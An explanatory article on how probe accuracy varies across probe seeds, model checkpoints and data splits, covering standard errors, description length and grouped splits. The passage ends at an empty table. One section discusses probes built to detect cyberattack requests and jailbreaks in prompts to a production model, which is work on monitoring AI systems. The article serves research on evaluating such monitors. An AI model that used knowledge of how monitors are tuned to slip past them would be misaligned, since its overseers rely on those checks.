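# Variation in Probe Accuracy Across Probe Seeds, Model Seeds and Data Splits

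## What a probe's accuracy estimates and why it varies

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the internal activations of a neural network to find out whether a classifier can recover some property of the input from them. A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers, the activations. A language model has one such list for every token (a word or a piece of a word) at every layer. The researcher runs text through the frozen network, stores the activations and trains only the probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), an early source of the term, compares probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once without affecting it.

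Part-of-speech tagging is a common probing task. The probe receives the activations for one token, say "walked" in a particular sentence, and must predict its grammatical category, here a past-tense verb. The researcher runs the sentences of a human-tagged corpus through the network and keeps the activations of one layer. They train the probe on part of the corpus and count how many tokens it tags correctly in another part. They repeat this for each layer, training a new probe from scratch every time. The curve of scores across the layers is called the layer profile.

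Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, followed this procedure with ELMo, an early pretrained language model with three layers of representations. They used 45 tags, about 950,000 training tokens and a test set of 56,684 tokens. Their probe, a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, scored 93.7% at layer 0, which represents each word without its context, 97.5% at layer 1 and 97.3% at layer 2. The gain from layer 0 to layer 1 is large, but it is much less clear whether the 0.2-point drop from layer 1 to layer 2 means anything. Most of the difficulty in interpreting layer profiles comes from gaps of about that size.

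Profiles take other shapes too. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the class of the image, and the error fell almost continuously from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models for two properties of words. Accuracy for inflection (plural, past tense and so on) stayed near 0.9 to 1.0 through all the layers in English, while accuracy for the identity of the word's base form started high and fell with depth, most steeply in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) also reports a nearly flat profile, with accuracies of 0.87, 0.88 and 0.87 at three successive depths. Its classifiers used features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a few active features. The drop in Turkish is clear without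 a statistical test, but when a profile is nearly flat, a claim about which layer is best depends on how much the scores would change if the study were repeated.

### What the number estimates

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) formally defines a probe as a function g that maps f_l(x), the activations of the original network f at layer l for input x, to a predicted property. The probe's reported performance depends on g, f, the dataset used to train f, and the dataset used to train and test g. Its accuracy therefore estimates how often this kind of probe, trained on this much data from this network, would label a new token correctly. A different probe on the same activations can have a different accuracy.

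According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high accuracy means that the property can be decoded from the activations. This is a correlational finding and does not show that the network uses the property. The probe may also learn the task by itself. Voita and Titov gave their probe a control task in which every word type received a random tag, so that only memorization could help. At layer 0, the probe scored 96.3% on the random tags and 93.7% on the real ones. Error bars don't address this problem because they measure how much a score would vary on repetition, and a repeatable score can still reflect memorization.

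### Four sources of variation

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treat any benchmark score as one draw of a random variable, because the same study with different arbitrary choices would have produced a different score. Four such choices matter in a probing study.

The probe seed is the random number that sets the probe's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Changing only this seed, with the same activations and data, shows how repeatable the measurement is. The seed's effect depends on the kind of probe. Alain and Bengio point out that fitting a linear probe with the usual classification loss is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum. Li and Subramani solve for their linear probe with a formula that uses no random numbers. Training a probe with hidden layers, like the one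 on ELMo, is not guaranteed to avoid local minima.

The training examples are also a sample, and a different sample of the same size would produce a probe with different weights and a different accuracy. A result may therefore depend on which sentences were in the training set. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) addresses this by averaging the accuracy at each layer over 10 random train-test splits, which change the training and test examples together.

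The test examples affect how precisely a researcher can estimate a probe's accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating test questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The researcher wants to know the accuracy on that population but can measure it only on the sample, which may contain a few more or fewer hard tokens than usual.

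The pretraining seed fixes the network's initial weights and, usually, the order of its pretraining data. Two networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds have different activations, so probes on them will score differently. This variation matters for judging whether a finding holds for the recipe or only for the one network the researcher downloaded.

In some papers, a new seed changes more than one of these sources of variation. In the part-of-speech experiments of *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020), each of the four seeds gave both a new probe initialization and a new random subsample of the data, so a reader cannot tell how much of the spread across the runs came from each.

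Bouthillier and colleagues changed one source of variation at a time, 200 times each, in five image, text and biology tasks. Resampling the data produced the most variance, and varying the initial weights generally produced less than half as much. They trained or fine-tuned complete models, so this ranking may not hold for small probes on frozen activations.

### Claims about an artifact and claims about a procedure

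The researcher's intended claim determines which of these sources belong in an error bar. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the artifact, meaning one particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, training data, initialization scheme and loss function. A study of a single checkpoint (one saved set of network weights) is a study of an artifact.

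The claim that part of speech is easier to decode at layer 1 than at layer 2 in the released ELMo is about an artifact, one particular trained network. The pretraining seed doesn't matter for this claim because it concerns no other network, but the probe seed, training examples and test examples still do. The claim that training a network the way ELMo was trained makes part of speech easiest to decode at layer 1 is about a procedure. For that claim, the released ELMo is a sample of one, however many tokens the test set holds. Most published results rest on a small number of public checkpoints, as Sellam and colleagues observe, which is why they released 25 separately pretrained copies of the language model BERT. Either kind of claim is legitimate, but it is a problem when a paper measures the artifact and states its conclusion about the procedure.

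### Statistical terms

The standard deviation measures the spread of single results, such as the accuracies from ten probe seeds. The standard error measures the uncertainty of an estimate, such as the average of those accuracies. For independent results, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of results, so it shrinks as results accumulate while the standard deviation does not. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. When the estimate follows a bell curve, the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

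The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no effect, such as that two layers have the same true accuracy. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

### An additive model of the variance

Suppose a researcher has m checkpoints from the same recipe, trains r probes with different seeds on each, scores all of them on the same n test examples and reports the mean accuracy. The score of one run can be written as the true mean accuracy plus a deviation for the checkpoint, a deviation for the probe run and a deviation for the test set. If these deviations are independent, their variances add, and the variance of the reported mean is

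$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{s_M^2}{m} + \frac{s_P^2}{m\,r} + \frac{s_X^2}{n}$$

Here s_M² is the variance of accuracy between checkpoints that differ in pretraining seed, s_P² is the variance between probe runs on the same checkpoint, and s_X² is the variance of the score between individual test examples. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. The terms have different divisors because there are m checkpoints, m times r probe runs, and n test examples that every run shares. Sellam and colleagues prove a similar split, in which the error of a mean over pretraining seeds separates into a seed term, a test-example term, and a remainder that goes to zero faster than either.

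An invented example shows what the divisors do. Let s_M be 0.4 percentage points and s_P 0.1 points, and let the accuracy be 97.4%.

| Checkpoints (m) | Probe runs on each (r) | Test examples (n) | Standard error, claim about the procedure | Standard error, claim about the one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
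| 10 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.21 | – |

The last column omits the s_M term because the checkpoint is then the object of study. For the claim about the procedure, ten probe runs on one checkpoint or a test set ten times as large would barely reduce the error, while ten checkpoints with one probe each cut it by half. Bouthillier and colleagues give the general form of this limit. If k runs share some fixed choice, so that their scores have an average correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is σ²/k + ρσ²(k−1)/k, where σ² is the variance of one run. As k grows, this approaches ρσ².

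The model has no term for interactions, such as a checkpoint that does unusually badly on one group of test examples. Bouthillier and colleagues warn that the separate contributions in their experiments were not independent and did not simply add up to the total. The model also has no term for the choice of training examples. If all m × r probes learn from the same training set, that set's peculiarities affect every run, and the formula gives the uncertainty for that training set only. To generalize further, a researcher has to redraw the training data as well.

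### The test-sampling term

The term s_X²/n is the one that anybody can compute from a published score. Each token is either right (1) or wrong (0), so for a single run with accuracy p the variance between examples is p(1−p), and the standard error from test sampling is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The binomial standard error of an accuracy p measured on n test examples is √(p(1−p)/n). For an accuracy of 97.4% on 1,000 examples, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from about 96.4% to 98.4%. On 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.16 points and the interval runs from 97.1% to 97.7%. Bouthillier and colleagues compared this formula with the spread they observed when resampling the data in three classification tasks and found a reasonable match.

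The bell-curve interval is unreliable on small test sets. With 100 examples and the same accuracy, its upper end would be above 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using such intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points and shows that they can also fail when the examples come in related groups.

Tokens are grouped into sentences, and errors within a sentence are related. If the network processes a sentence incorrectly, the probe is likely to mistag several of its words, so 20 tokens from one sentence carry less information than 20 tokens from 20 sentences. The binomial formula assumes independent errors and therefore underestimates the standard error. Miller corrects for this with the clustered standard error, which adds the products of the deviations for every pair of examples in the same group to the ordinary variance. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622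 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. On another reading test, RACE-H, the increase was only from 0.46 to 0.51, so the size of the correction has to be estimated from the data. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) makes much the same adjustment by adding a random deviation for each group to the model of the scores.

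The ELMo test set has 56,684 tokens in 2,416 sentences, about 23 per sentence. The binomial formula gives a standard error of 0.07 points at 97.4% accuracy. If errors within a sentence have a correlation of 0.05, a standard correction for groups of equal size raises the standard error to about 0.10. In the extreme case, where the probe gets each sentence entirely right or entirely wrong, the effective sample size is the 2,416 sentences and the standard error is 0.32. The 0.2-point gap between layers 1 and 2 lies between the smallest and largest of these estimates. These standard errors apply to one layer's score. Both layers were scored on the same tokens, so a paired test of the difference can be more sensitive than the two separate error bars suggest.

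## Retraining the probe: variation across probe seeds

Changing the probe seed is the way to repeat a probing study that takes the least compute, because the researcher retrains only the probe. Some probes, though, are certain to give the same result with every seed.

### When the seed matters

Logistic regression is the usual linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. For a property with two values, coded as y = 1 and y = −1, regularized training means finding the weights w that minimize

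$$J(w) = \sum_{i} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i\, w \cdot x_i}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here x_i is the activation vector of training example i. The first term grows when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The second term penalizes large weights, and λ, a positive number, sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes J strictly convex, so J is always lower at the midpoint between two different weight vectors than the average of its values at the two. If two different weight vectors both minimized J, J would be even lower at their midpoint, which is impossible. Exactly one weight vector therefore minimizes J, and a solver that runs until it converges will find it from any starting weights and with any ordering of the data. Ten seeds give the same probe ten times, apart from rounding. The standard deviation is zero because the solution is unique, and it does not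 measure how the accuracy would change with other training or test sentences.

This argument holds only if the probe is trained with the penalty and to convergence. Without the penalty, a probe with more activation dimensions than training examples can usually separate the training labels perfectly in infinitely many ways, and scaling up its weights then always lowers the loss further. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the final weights depend on where training started and when it stopped. In plain gradient descent, every update is a weighted sum of the training activations, so any part of the random initial weights that is perpendicular to all of those activations never changes, and it can still affect the scores of new examples.

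Stopping training before convergence has a similar effect. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of probe, with 100 seeds each, on activations from Gemma-2 9B, an open language model from Google. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814 on a set of public classification tasks, while logistic regression in earlier work had reached 0.944. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for much larger probes. The best seed's AUROC was 0.014 above the median for this linear probe, but only 0.007 above it for a standard attention probe, whose training problem is not convex. A converged, regularized linear probe would have had no spread, so the spread probably reflects incomplete training. When a linear probe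 varies across seeds, it is better to fix the training before averaging over seeds.

Probes with hidden layers vary across seeds even when their training goes well. Swapping two hidden units leaves every prediction unchanged, so the original and the swapped probe have the same loss. Averaging the weights of these two probes makes the two units identical, so they act as one unit and the averaged probe usually fits worse. The loss therefore has many separate low points, and the seed influences which one training reaches. An attention-based probe learns how to weight and score each token and multiplies the weight by the score, which also makes its training non-convex.

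### How much accuracy varies

Voita and Titov trained their ELMo probe, which has two hidden layers, with seeds 0 to 4. With seed 0, it scored 97.38% at layer 1 and 97.48% at layer 2. With seed 1, it scored 97.48% at layer 1 and 97.31% at layer 2, so training each probe only once could have produced either ranking. Of the 56,684 test tokens, the layer 1 probe got about 57 fewer right than the layer 2 probe with seed 0, and about 96 more with seed 1.

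Despite the flip, layer 1 seems to have a small advantage that a single pair of runs can easily miss. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units, and layer 1 scored higher in all ten, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. The gap was smallest in the setting they used for the seed experiment. If the layers were equally good on these data and the noise in each run were independent, the same layer would score higher in all ten settings only about once in 512 studies. The ten results share their training and test tokens, so they support a ranking only for this dataset and checkpoint.

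Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, found that the probe seed mattered little. They wanted to know whether a probe for grammar relies on the meanings of words, so they replaced the nouns, verbs and other content words in a corpus with words that occur in the same grammatical context. The resulting sentences are mostly grammatical but meaningless. Their probe reconstructs a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, its head, and labels the link (subject, object and so on). A linear classifier predicts the label, and a learned matrix projects the activations into a space where the distance between two words should match the number of links between them in the tree.

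In a pilot study, Arps and colleagues trained this probe with three seeds in each of five languages and tested every probe on five separately generated nonsense test sets. The standard deviations ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 points. The largest was for the attachment score, the share of words whose head the probe identifies correctly, on English nonsense text. Arps and colleagues concluded that one run was enough for their main experiments. This was reasonable for their question, because nonsense text lowered the attachment scores in the pilot by 3.2 to 7.5 points, far more than they varied across seeds.

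The same standard deviation would be a serious problem when measuring a 0.2-point gap between layers. The two studies are consistent about the size of the seed effect, since the scores Voita and Titov quote changed by 0.10 and 0.17 points between two seeds. They reach different conclusions because the gaps they measure differ in size.

In the pilot, the spread also depended on the kind of probe. On the original sentences, where only the probe seed changed, the standard deviation was smaller for label accuracy than for the attachment score in every language (0.10 against 0.31 points in English). This is consistent with the mathematics, since training the label classifier is a convex problem and training the distance matrix is not. A matrix and its negative give identical distances, but the zero matrix halfway between them puts every word at distance zero from every other. The label scores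 were also higher, which leaves less room for variation, so convexity may not be the whole explanation.

The 15 scores per language on nonsense text come from only three trained probes, so treating them as independent would be pseudo-replication and would understate the uncertainty from the probe seed. The sources of variation also differ by language. For English attachment, the standard deviation was 0.31 on original text and 0.35 on nonsense text, so the probe seed seems to account for most of the spread. For Russian, it was 0.02 on original text and 0.15 on nonsense text, so the choice of nonsense words probably mattered more.

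### How many seeds

A standard deviation from three seeds is a rough estimate. If the scores are normally distributed, a researcher can calculate a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation as a multiple of the estimate.

| Seeds | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 |
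| 100 | 0.88 to 1.2 |

An estimate of 0.3 points from three seeds is compatible with a true value of almost 2 points, so three seeds are too few to show that a probe is stable, though they can be enough to detect a badly unstable one.

Comparing two layers takes more probe seeds when the gap between them is smaller. Suppose both layers have a seed standard deviation of 0.31 points, as in the English attachment scores, and r probes are trained on each. The standard error of the difference between the two averages, from the probe seed alone, is 0.31 × √(2/r). With three seeds per layer it is 0.25 points, which is larger than a 0.2-point gap. With about 20 seeds per layer it falls to 0.1 points, so a 0.2-point gap is two standard errors.

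### Seed spread and test sampling error

A probe's accuracy can vary little across seeds and still be very imprecise. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, probed seven language models for a point of grammar known as control. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary would leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John would. The probe must choose the right person from the activations. The benchmark has 48 items in English, Chinese and German. Lu and colleagues trained the probe on 47 items, tested it on the one left out and repeated this for every item, so each reported accuracy is a multiple of 1/48, or about 2.1 points.

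Their probe is a logistic regression, but the seed still affects it. They used no weight decay and stopped after exactly 100 passes through the data, and the activations have far more dimensions than there are items, so the probe meets neither condition for a unique solution.

They repeated the training with three seeds and reported standard deviations from 0.000 to 0.064. The largest was for the base version of Gemma-4 E4B, whose probe got 29, 23 and 30 items right, a mean of 56.9%. They divided the sum of squared deviations by three, the number of seeds. Dividing by two, as is usual when estimating a standard deviation from a sample, gives 0.079.

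The error from having only 48 test items is at least as large. At 56.9%, the binomial standard error is 7.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 71%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. For Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, the probe got 30 items right with each of the three seeds, so the seed standard deviation was zero, but the sampling standard error was still 7.0 points. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and when they resampled their items in groups of translations, the 95% intervals were 23 to 42 points wide. They also rule out variation in probe training as an explanation for their main finding, that probes recover more than the models express in their answers. The three seeds make a lucky initialization an unlikely explanation, but they don't show how the scores would change with 48 other items.

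The choice of probe seed also changed one of the comparisons between models. With the first seed, the probe's accuracy was 93.8% on the base version of Qwen3-0.6B and 83.3% on the version trained to follow instructions. With the third seed, it was 89.6% on both. The relative loss in probe accuracy from instruction training ranged from 0% to 13% across the three seeds, so the 11.2% that Lu and colleagues give is much less certain than it looks. They claim that instruction training reduced the accuracy of the model's own answers by 14.1%, which is larger than the probe's loss under all three seeds.

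### Description length

Voita and Titov proposed replacing accuracy with minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. If both use a probe that gives the correct label probability p, transmitting that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct, and large when it is confident and wrong.

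The receiver also needs the probe. In the online code, the sender avoids transmitting the probe's weights by having both parties train the same probe on the labels sent so far:

1. The parties agree on the kind of probe, its training procedure, its random seed and how to divide the data into blocks.
2. The sender transmits the first block without any probe, at log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels.
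3. Both parties train a probe on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses it to encode the next block.
4. They repeat the previous step, training a new probe on a larger set each time, until the receiver has every label.

If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n, the total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

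where θ_i stands for the probe trained on the first t_i examples. A layer gets a short code if a probe can predict its labels well after training on few examples.

Suppose a dataset has eight examples with two possible labels, split into blocks that end at examples 2, 4 and 8. On layer A, a probe trained on the first two examples gives each correct label in the next block a probability of 0.8, while on layer B it gives 0.6. On both layers, a probe trained on the first four examples gives each correct label in the last block a probability of 0.9.

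| | First block (2 labels) | Second block (2 labels) | Third block (4 labels) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 2.00 bits | 0.64 bits | 0.61 bits | 3.25 bits |
| Layer B | 2.00 bits | 1.47 bits | 0.61 bits | 4.08 bits |

Without a probe, encoding the eight labels would take 8 bits. Every prediction in the example is correct, so both layers have the same accuracy, but layer B has a longer code because its probe needs more examples before it assigns high probability to the correct labels.

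For part of speech in ELMo, the online code was 96 kilobits at layer 1 and 115 at layer 2, a difference of about 20%, while the accuracies differed by 0.2 points. Voita and Titov report that the code lengths were stable over the same five seeds that flipped the accuracy ranking, and that they differed clearly between the layers. The result also held across their ten probe settings, where the code length ranged from 87 to 96 kilobits at layer 1 and from 107 to 116 at layer 2.

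Two features of the online code probably help it separate the layers. It scores the probe's probabilities, which carry more information than a count of right and wrong answers. It also scores every label after the first block, about 949,000 in all, against 56,684 in the ordinary test set. However, description length measures how easily a probe can learn the task from a layer, including from very little data, so the layer that clearly wins on this measure may not have the highest accuracy after training on all the data.

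The code length also depends on the block boundaries. If the blocks in the invented example ended at examples 4 and 8, both layers would need 4 bits for the first block and 0.61 for the second, a total of 4.61 bits each. Layer A's advantage would disappear, because it came entirely from the probe trained on two examples. Voita and Titov set the boundaries at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on up to 100%. They did not vary these boundaries or the order of the data, which determines which sentences are in the small early blocks. A researcher who uses the online code should shuffle the data several times and report the spread of the resulting lengths.

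Some differences between layers are too small to interpret even when measured in bits. Voita and Titov also computed a variational code, in which the sender transmits the probe's weights explicitly and their cost in bits counts toward the code length. In a second set of tasks on another version of ELMo, the better layer for recognizing named entities depended on the code: the variational code was 27 kilobits at layer 1 and 30 at layer 2, while the online code was 27 and 26. The layer ranking for classifying relations between words also depended on the code. The seed experiment covered neither task. Description length also doesn't make it safer to generalize from one model to the procedure that trained it, since the part-of-speech result comes from one ELMo checkpoint and a retrained ELMo could have different code lengths.

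### Average performance and the best of k seeds

Researchers can use a set of seeds to estimate either the average performance of a probe trained with a random seed or the performance of the probe with the best validation score out of k. The average suits a comparison between layers if the question is how a typical probe performs. The best of k suits deployment, because the developer will train many probes and use only one. It can also suit a study of what can be decoded from a layer at all, since it discards runs in which training failed.

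The best of k seeds usually scores higher than the average seed, and the difference grows with k. If validation and test scores across seeds follow a joint normal distribution, picking the seed with the best validation score raises the expected test score by ρ × c_k × σ over the average seed, where σ is the standard deviation of the test score across seeds and ρ is the correlation between validation and test scores. The factor c_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, about 0.85 for 3 seeds, 1.16 for 5, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100. Comparisons between layers need the same k for each layer, because comparing the best of 100 seeds on one layer with the best of 5 on another can favor the first by up to 1.35 standard deviations when the layers are equal.

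Seed selection also has to use validation data. Picking the seed with the highest test score amounts to setting ρ to 1, and the reported score then overstates how well the probe would do on new examples.

Kramár and colleagues studied how much seed selection improves probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained each probe architecture with 100 seeds, selected the seed with the lowest validation loss and reported its test loss, a weighted average of error rates. Selection lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average compared with the median seed, but the median improvement was only 0.003. The best architecture's test loss was about 0.04 lower than that of a linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend that developers put more effort into the architecture than into the seed.

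For that linear probe, the test loss was 0.064 with the median seed, 0.062 with the selected seed and 0.061 with the seed that did best on the test data. A small range is expected because the problem is nearly convex. Other architectures had much wider ranges, and selecting seeds on validation data often missed the best ones. In one case, the median loss was 0.038 and the best seed's loss was 0.018, but the selected seed's loss was 0.035. In another, the selected seed did slightly worse than the median. Validation scores predicted test loss poorly partly because Kramár and colleagues deliberately drew the validation and test data from different distributions. For example, very long prompts and known jailbreaks counted only toward the test loss.

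Kramár and colleagues estimated how often the best of 100 seeds of one architecture would have a lower test loss than the best of 100 seeds of another. They used a bootstrap, resampling the trained seeds and repeating the selection each time. Their chosen probe, which computes attention-weighted averages over short windows of tokens and takes the highest, beat both linear baselines in every bootstrap sample. They say that none of their top methods overlapped with the linear baselines, but their table gives one of those methods a win frequency of "> 0.999" rather than 1.0. Win frequencies among the top methods were close to 0.5. The chosen probe's was 0.51 against an architecture found by AlphaEvolve, an automated program-search system, and 0.48 against a variant of itself.

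These frequencies depend mostly on the test losses of about three of the 100 probes trained per architecture. If each bootstrap sample draws 100 seeds with replacement from the 100 trained, the seed with the lowest validation loss appears in the sample with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and is selected whenever it appears. The best three seeds account for 95% of the selections. Kramár and colleagues note that an ordinary bootstrap keeps selecting the same seed, so for the error bars in their main figure they fit a smooth distribution to the validation and test losses and draw new pairs from it 20,000 times.

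Neither procedure resamples the test examples. The error bars for the probes show how much the result would change if Kramár and colleagues trained another 100 seeds and tested them on the same prompts. The error bars for the language models they compare with the probes show the uncertainty from a finite test set, with no retraining. They justify the difference by arguing that seed selection adds more variance to the probe results than test sampling does. Bars on the same chart therefore measure different kinds of uncertainty, so a reader cannot judge a difference between a probe and a language model by checking whether their bars overlap.

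The missing test uncertainty hardly matters for the comparison with the linear probe that averages over tokens, which missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts while the chosen probe missed 3%. It matters much more for the comparison among the top methods. False alarms on long, harmless prompts have one of the heaviest weights in the loss, and the test set has 812 such prompts. The chosen probe raised a false alarm on 10 of them, the AlphaEvolve probe on 14 and the variant on 15. The binomial standard error for 10 out of 812 is about three prompts, so a different set of test prompts could easily change the order of the three. A bootstrap that covered the uncertainty from both seeds and test prompts would need every probe's decision on every test prompt. In each repetition, it would redraw the seeds and the prompts, pick the seed with the lowest validation loss and compute that probe's loss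 on the redrawn prompts.

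## Dividing the data: variation across splits and test sets

A new probe seed changes how a probe learns from a given training set, while a new data split changes which examples the probe is trained and tested on. The way the data is split also determines how closely the test examples resemble the training examples. If near-copies of training examples end up in the test set, the score can be badly misleading, and splitting the data again by the same method reproduces the error.

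### Keeping related examples together

If a part-of-speech probe sees "walked" fifty times in training, it can tag "walked" correctly in the test set just by remembering the word. Voita and Titov's ELMo probe learned its random tags this way. Tokens from one sentence share a context, sentences from one template share most of their words, and texts on one topic share vocabulary, so a probe can exploit those overlaps too. A researcher can prevent this with a grouped split:

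1. Decide what should be new to the probe at test time, and label every example with its group. To find out whether the probe can handle unfamiliar words, group by word type. To find out whether it can handle new text, group by sentence, template or document.
2. Look for identical or nearly identical activation vectors and put them in the same group.
3. Assign whole groups at random to the training, validation and test sets, keeping the mix of labels similar in each.
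4. Repeat the assignment, perhaps ten times, and save every division.
5. Use the same saved divisions for every layer, so that no layer gets an easier test set than another.

Splitting related examples between the training and test sets can push a score up or down. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a probe trained on a dataset that stores each example in two versions, one where the text conflicts with the model's memory and one where it doesn't. A random split often put one version in training and the other in the test set. The two versions are nearly identical but have opposite labels, so a probe that remembers the training version gets the test version wrong. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and it rose to 0.56 when both versions stayed on the same side. Accuracy also varied by layer, reaching about 0.88 at the best one,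 so a researcher who chose a layer using the random split would have relied on misleading scores.

Duplicates with the same label have the opposite effect. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a control probe had an AUROC close to 1.0 in conditions designed to contain no signal, because some bit-identical activation vectors were in both the training and the test data. Grouping the duplicates removed the leak.

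Other studies found much smaller effects. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) probed for an ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state of the process that generated a sequence. These beliefs change slowly, so a random split places test positions between very similar training positions. The probes explained a median of 98.6% of the variance with a random split, 97.0% when trained on the first fifth of the positions and 97.6% when tested on a different sequence. They therefore still explained nearly all the variance under the strictest split, though the unexplained share roughly doubled, from 1.4% to 3.0%. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) probed for errors in reasoning, and keeping all variants of a problem on the same side of the split changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in five models.

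*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that random splits inflated the AUROC of bias probes on GPT-2 models by at most 0.011. It attributes the small effect to using the same set of contexts for the biased and neutral prompts, and warns that naturally occurring text lacks this protection. It also suggests using the gap between random and grouped scores to measure leakage. Running both splits takes little extra compute because the activations are already stored.

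Topics are harder to separate because they can correlate with the label throughout a corpus. Essays by language learners, for example, often answer exam questions set for a particular proficiency level, so a probe can infer the level from the topic. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tests for this by withholding an entire corpus from training.

A grouped split that tests only on unseen word types removes "the", "of" and most other common words from the test set, so the score no longer estimates accuracy on ordinary text. It is the right choice when memorization is the main concern. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) separated the target words this way, and probes still reached accuracies of up to about 80% for properties that the models' training task did not require, so word memorization could not explain the result.

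### Standard splits and random splits

Many datasets come with a standard split that every study uses. This makes published scores comparable, but it does not show whether a ranking would hold on another split of the same data. Gorman and Bedrick (2019) tested this with part-of-speech taggers in *We need to talk about standard splits*. The taggers are complete systems that work directly from text, but their accuracies and the gaps between them are similar to those of the ELMo probes.

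Gorman and Bedrick selected nine taggers that their developers described as state of the art, and got six to run. They first trained and tested them on the standard split of the Penn Treebank, a hand-tagged collection of Wall Street Journal articles. They reproduced the published ranking, and every pairwise difference was statistically significant. They then repeated the comparisons on 20 random splits, with 80% of the sentences for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. They did the same with OntoNotes, a smaller set of mostly the same articles, retagged by a single annotator. For the random splits, they used a stricter significance threshold to allow for the 20 tests.

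| Comparison | Penn Treebank: splits where the second tagger was significantly better | OntoNotes: same |
|---|---|---|
| TnT and Collins | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Collins and LAPOS | 20 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| LAPOS and Stanford | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Stanford and NLP4J | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| NLP4J and Flair | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

On the standard split, the Stanford tagger beat LAPOS by 97.35% to 97.22%, a difference of about 170 of 129,654 tokens. On the random splits, it scored lower than LAPOS in 2 of 20 trials on the Penn Treebank and in 14 of 20 on OntoNotes. Gorman and Bedrick conclude that some published improvements are overfitted to the standard split. The Penn Treebank result is also compatible with a small real advantage, because the Stanford tagger did at least as well in the other 18 trials and a gap of 0.1 points would often not meet the strict threshold. The OntoNotes result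 is harder to explain that way, because LAPOS usually scored higher.

Accuracy was slightly higher on the random splits than on the standard one. Gorman and Bedrick think this is because they shuffled individual sentences. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" appears 15 times in one training document and only once in the test set, but shuffling would spread those sentences across both sets. Random splits of whole documents would show how a ranking varies without this overlap.

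Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, argue that random splits are too optimistic because they test a system only on text from the corpus that trained it. They studied seven language tasks. Two were probes on the language model BERT that used logistic regression with a penalty, one predicting which of a set of words a sentence contains and the other whether two neighboring words have been swapped. They compared four ways of testing:

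- They averaged the results over several random splits.
- They put the longest sentences, about 10% of the data, in the test set.
- They chose a random example and put its nearest neighbors in the test set, which makes the test data unlike the training data.
- They collected new samples from similar sources. For the probes, the original sentences came from the Toronto Book Corpus and the new ones from Project Gutenberg books.

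The scores below are error reductions, (p − b)/(1 − b), where p is the system's accuracy and b is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means no errors.

| Task | Random split | Longest sentences | Nearest neighbors | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
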